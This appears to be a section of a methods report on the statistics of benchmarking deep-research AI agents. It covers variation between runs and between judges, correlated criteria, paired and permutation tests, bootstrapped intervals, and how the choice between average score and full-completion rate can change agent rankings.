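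The same agent can also write very different reports on the same question. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's research agent one cybersecurity question ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of pages cited in both by the number cited in either. The median was just over 0.01, so two typical reports with 79 sources each had one or two in common. The same measure for names of companies, products and hacking groups was 0.12. Different pages can support the same facts, so the quality of the reports may have varied much less than their sources.

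Small differences early in a run can have large effects, because they change what the agent searches for next. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) added randomness to one part of an agent at a time. When they added it to the agent's reasoning at the first step, two runs gave different answers 59% of the time, compared with 32% at the third step. The web also adds variation. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that Google's results diverged when the same 100 queries were sent a week apart.

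*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that an agent's score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run. The judge adds variation too, because it can give the same work different scores. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, repeating the runs gave standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 points for two models. Marking the same runs again gave 0.8 and 0.95 points.

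### Why thousands of criteria are not a large sample

Criteria within a task tend to pass or fail together, so the 2,593 criteria in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark provide less evidence than the same number of independent criteria would. In the tram example, one missed line determines four of the ten verdicts.

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks with C criteria each, and an evaluator calculates the average gap between two agents. The variance of that average is:

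variance = t² ÷ T + c² ÷ (T × C)

Here t is the standard deviation of the gap from task to task, including any luck in a run that affects a whole task, and c is the standard deviation of the gap from criterion to criterion within a task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding criteria to each task shrinks only the c term.

The table shows the effect for invented values of t (23 points) and c (50 points). The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

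| Tasks | Criteria per task | Criteria in total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 25 | 2,525 | 4.9 points |
| 101 | 250 | 25,250 | 4.5 points |
| 404 | 6 | 2,424 | 3.0 points |
| 404 | 25 | 10,100 | 2.4 points |

Ten times as many criteria barely narrow the margin. Spreading roughly the original number over four times as many tasks works much better.

*Mind2Web 2* argues that its 130 tasks are enough to tell agents apart because each has dozens to hundreds of points to check. In its own results, OpenAI Deep Research fully completed 28% of tasks, and its other answers scored about 36% on average. Even if each of those other answers had scored exactly 36%, the standard deviation across tasks would be 29 points. On the 120 tasks of the private test set, the average from a single run therefore has a margin of error of at least 5 points. The margin would be only 1.5 points if the roughly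 4,000 verdicts were all independent.

OpenAI's agent certainly beats ChatGPT Search on this benchmark, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.26, but its lead over Grok DeeperSearch, which averaged 0.52, is too small to be sure of. Across three runs, the averages for OpenAI's agent and Grok DeeperSearch had standard deviations of 4 and 2 points. That variation alone gives the 2-point gap between them a margin of error of about 5 points. Having many criteria makes each task's score more precise, but it can't substitute for having more tasks.

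The same problem arises wherever judgments share a source. In the study by Asthana and colleagues, the five marks that consultants gave each response had an average correlation of 0.60 with one another, so their average is only about as precise as an average of one and a half independent marks. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on chemistry exams, showing the judge five marked examples corrected 54 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong. A standard test that treated all 819 verdicts as independent would give a p-value of about 0.02, but Rao and Callison-Burch declined to run one because the verdicts came from only 121 students' answers.

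Tasks can be related too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that standard errors on reading tests were up to three times as large after accounting for the link between questions about the same passage. The 144 tasks of *DRBench Pro* come from only 48 starting articles, so a cautious analysis would treat the articles as the sample.

### Is 67.7% better than 66.4%?

Sharma and colleagues published their scores without margins of error. Gemini leads OpenAI by 1.3 points. Suppose the gap between the two agents has a standard deviation of 25 points from task to task. The standard error over 101 tasks would then be 25 ÷ √101, or 2.5 points, and the 95% margin would be 4.9. The true gap could be anywhere from 6.2 points in Gemini's favour to 3.6 in OpenAI's, so these scores can't establish which agent is better.

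The standard deviation of 25 points is an assumption, but a realistic one. Rao and Callison-Burch's results for the same two companies' agents on the 65 questions of *ResearcherBench* imply standard deviations of about 19 points with one judge and 24 with another. At 19 points, the margin on 101 tasks would still be 3.7 points.

A benchmark would need about 2,900 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.3 points. Gemini's 11.1-point lead over Perplexity is more than twice the margin of error, so 101 tasks are enough for that comparison.

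### Comparing agents task by task

These calculations use the gap on each task, which statisticians call a paired comparison. If two agents both do badly on hard tasks and well on easy ones, the difficulty largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In symbols:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the *ResearcherBench* reports, the 95% intervals for the average scores were 64.0% to 74.1% for Gemini and 56.9% to 67.0% for OpenAI. These intervals overlap, and the margin of error on the gap between the averages would be 7.1 points if we ignored the pairing. Accounting for the pairing reduces it to about 4.5 points.

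Rao and Callison-Burch tested the gap by permutation. If the agents were equally good, each question's gap would be as likely to favour one as the other. A program therefore flips the sign of each gap at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this 9,999 times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. They ran the test separately for two judges:

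| Judge | Gemini's lead over OpenAI | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3 points | 2.7 to 11.7 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9 points | −2.5 to 9.7 | 0.219 |

An evaluator can compute such intervals by bootstrapping. A program randomly draws 65 questions with replacement from the benchmark's 65, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the gap between the agents. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program must draw whole questions with all their criteria, because drawing criteria individually would wrongly treat them as independent.

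Comparing more agents creates more chances for a false alarm. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method. The method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With three agents, there are three pairs, so the p-value of 0.003 would become at most 0.009 and remain significant.

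### Would another judge agree?

The two judges in the table both put Gemini's agent first, and their intervals overlap widely. But a reader would be much more confident in that lead after seeing only Claude's marks than after seeing only Gemini 3 Flash's. The benchmark's original results, which used an older judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had OpenAI ahead by one point. Even the two newer judges picked the same best agent out of three on only 57% of the questions.

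Leniency changes the gap between two agents only if the judge is more lenient to one of them. Gemini 3 Flash, the more lenient of the two judges, raised the score of OpenAI's agent by about three points more than that of Google's, which accounts for the smaller lead. Wrong verdicts can also shrink a gap, as the section on model judges explained.

More tasks won't remove the error that comes from choosing one judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds a term for it that shrinks only with the number of judges. For the gap between two agents, the formula becomes roughly:

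variance = t² ÷ T + c² ÷ (T × C) + j² ÷ J

J is the number of judges, and j is the standard deviation across judges of the gap between the two agents' scores. A margin of error that leaves out variation between judges gets narrower as the benchmark grows, but it may be centred on the wrong value.

On a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between three judges made up 44% of the variance of the average score, while the wording of the prompt made up less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The choice of judge probably matters less for comparing two agents than for scoring one, because leniency that a judge shows to both agents cancels out.

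Extra judges needn't be expensive. Marking all three agents' reports cost Rao and Callison-Burch $112 with Claude and $18 with Gemini 3 Flash. With several judges, an evaluator can report the gap between agents under each judge as well as the average, so readers can see whether the ranking depends on a single judge.

### More runs or more tasks?

Running each agent several times on every task reduces the effect of luck on its score. Miller works through a case in which each answer is either right or wrong and every level of difficulty is equally common. Two runs per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

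Repeated runs can help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variation in difficulty. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must usually differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Pairing alone or averaging over runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from questions with right-or-wrong answers, so the benefit could differ for long reports.

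Small gaps still require many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that, on a set of 500 coding tasks, it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at individual tasks, or about $1.84 each. At that price, running a 101-task benchmark 36 times would cost about $6,700 per agent.

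Running an agent three times on 101 tasks still gives a sample of 101 tasks, not 303, so the evaluator should average the runs for each task before calculating a margin of error. *TVIR* (2026), which tests agents on reports that combine text and images, repeated its evaluations three times, found little variation, and concluded that the differences between systems were robust. The repeats support this conclusion for the tasks in the benchmark, but they can't show whether the systems would rank in the same order on other tasks.

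### Average score or full completion?

Two agents can also change places because of the number an evaluator chooses to publish. Suppose that agents P and Q each answer the tram question for 100 different regions:

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that meet every criterion | 40 | 15 |
| Average score of the other reports | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| **Average score** | **0.58** | **0.70** |
| **Full-completion rate** | **40%** | **15%** |

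A publisher who has a researcher finish every report should choose Q, which has the higher average score and leaves fewer gaps to fill. P is the better choice for someone who can use only reports that are already complete, because it has the higher full-completion rate. Neither agent is reliable enough for anyone who plans to act on the reports without checking them.

Real agents can also rank differently depending on the metric. In *Mind2Web 2*, Perplexity Deep Research had a higher average score than Grok DeepSearch (0.42 against 0.40) but a lower full-completion rate (15% against 18%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

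In the study by Asthana and colleagues, o3 had the highest average score, but Gemini passed every check most often, on 14.3% of tasks. The average also depends on a rule that sets a response's score to zero if the consultants gave it zero for any quality. Without this rule, o3's lead over Claude falls from 22.9 points to 11.3.

Acceptance requires high marks on both the checks and the qualities. The acceptance rate was 15.7% for o3 (11 of 70 tasks) and 12.9% for each of the others (nine tasks). With rates this low and so few tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two rates is about 12 percentage points, so a useful improvement could easily go unnoticed. A developer comparing two versions of an agent will usually learn more from the average score, because it also reflects progress on tasks that neither version completes.

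Evaluators should choose the main measure before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever measure puts their preferred agent first, and a p-value for that measure alone won't account for the others they could have picked.
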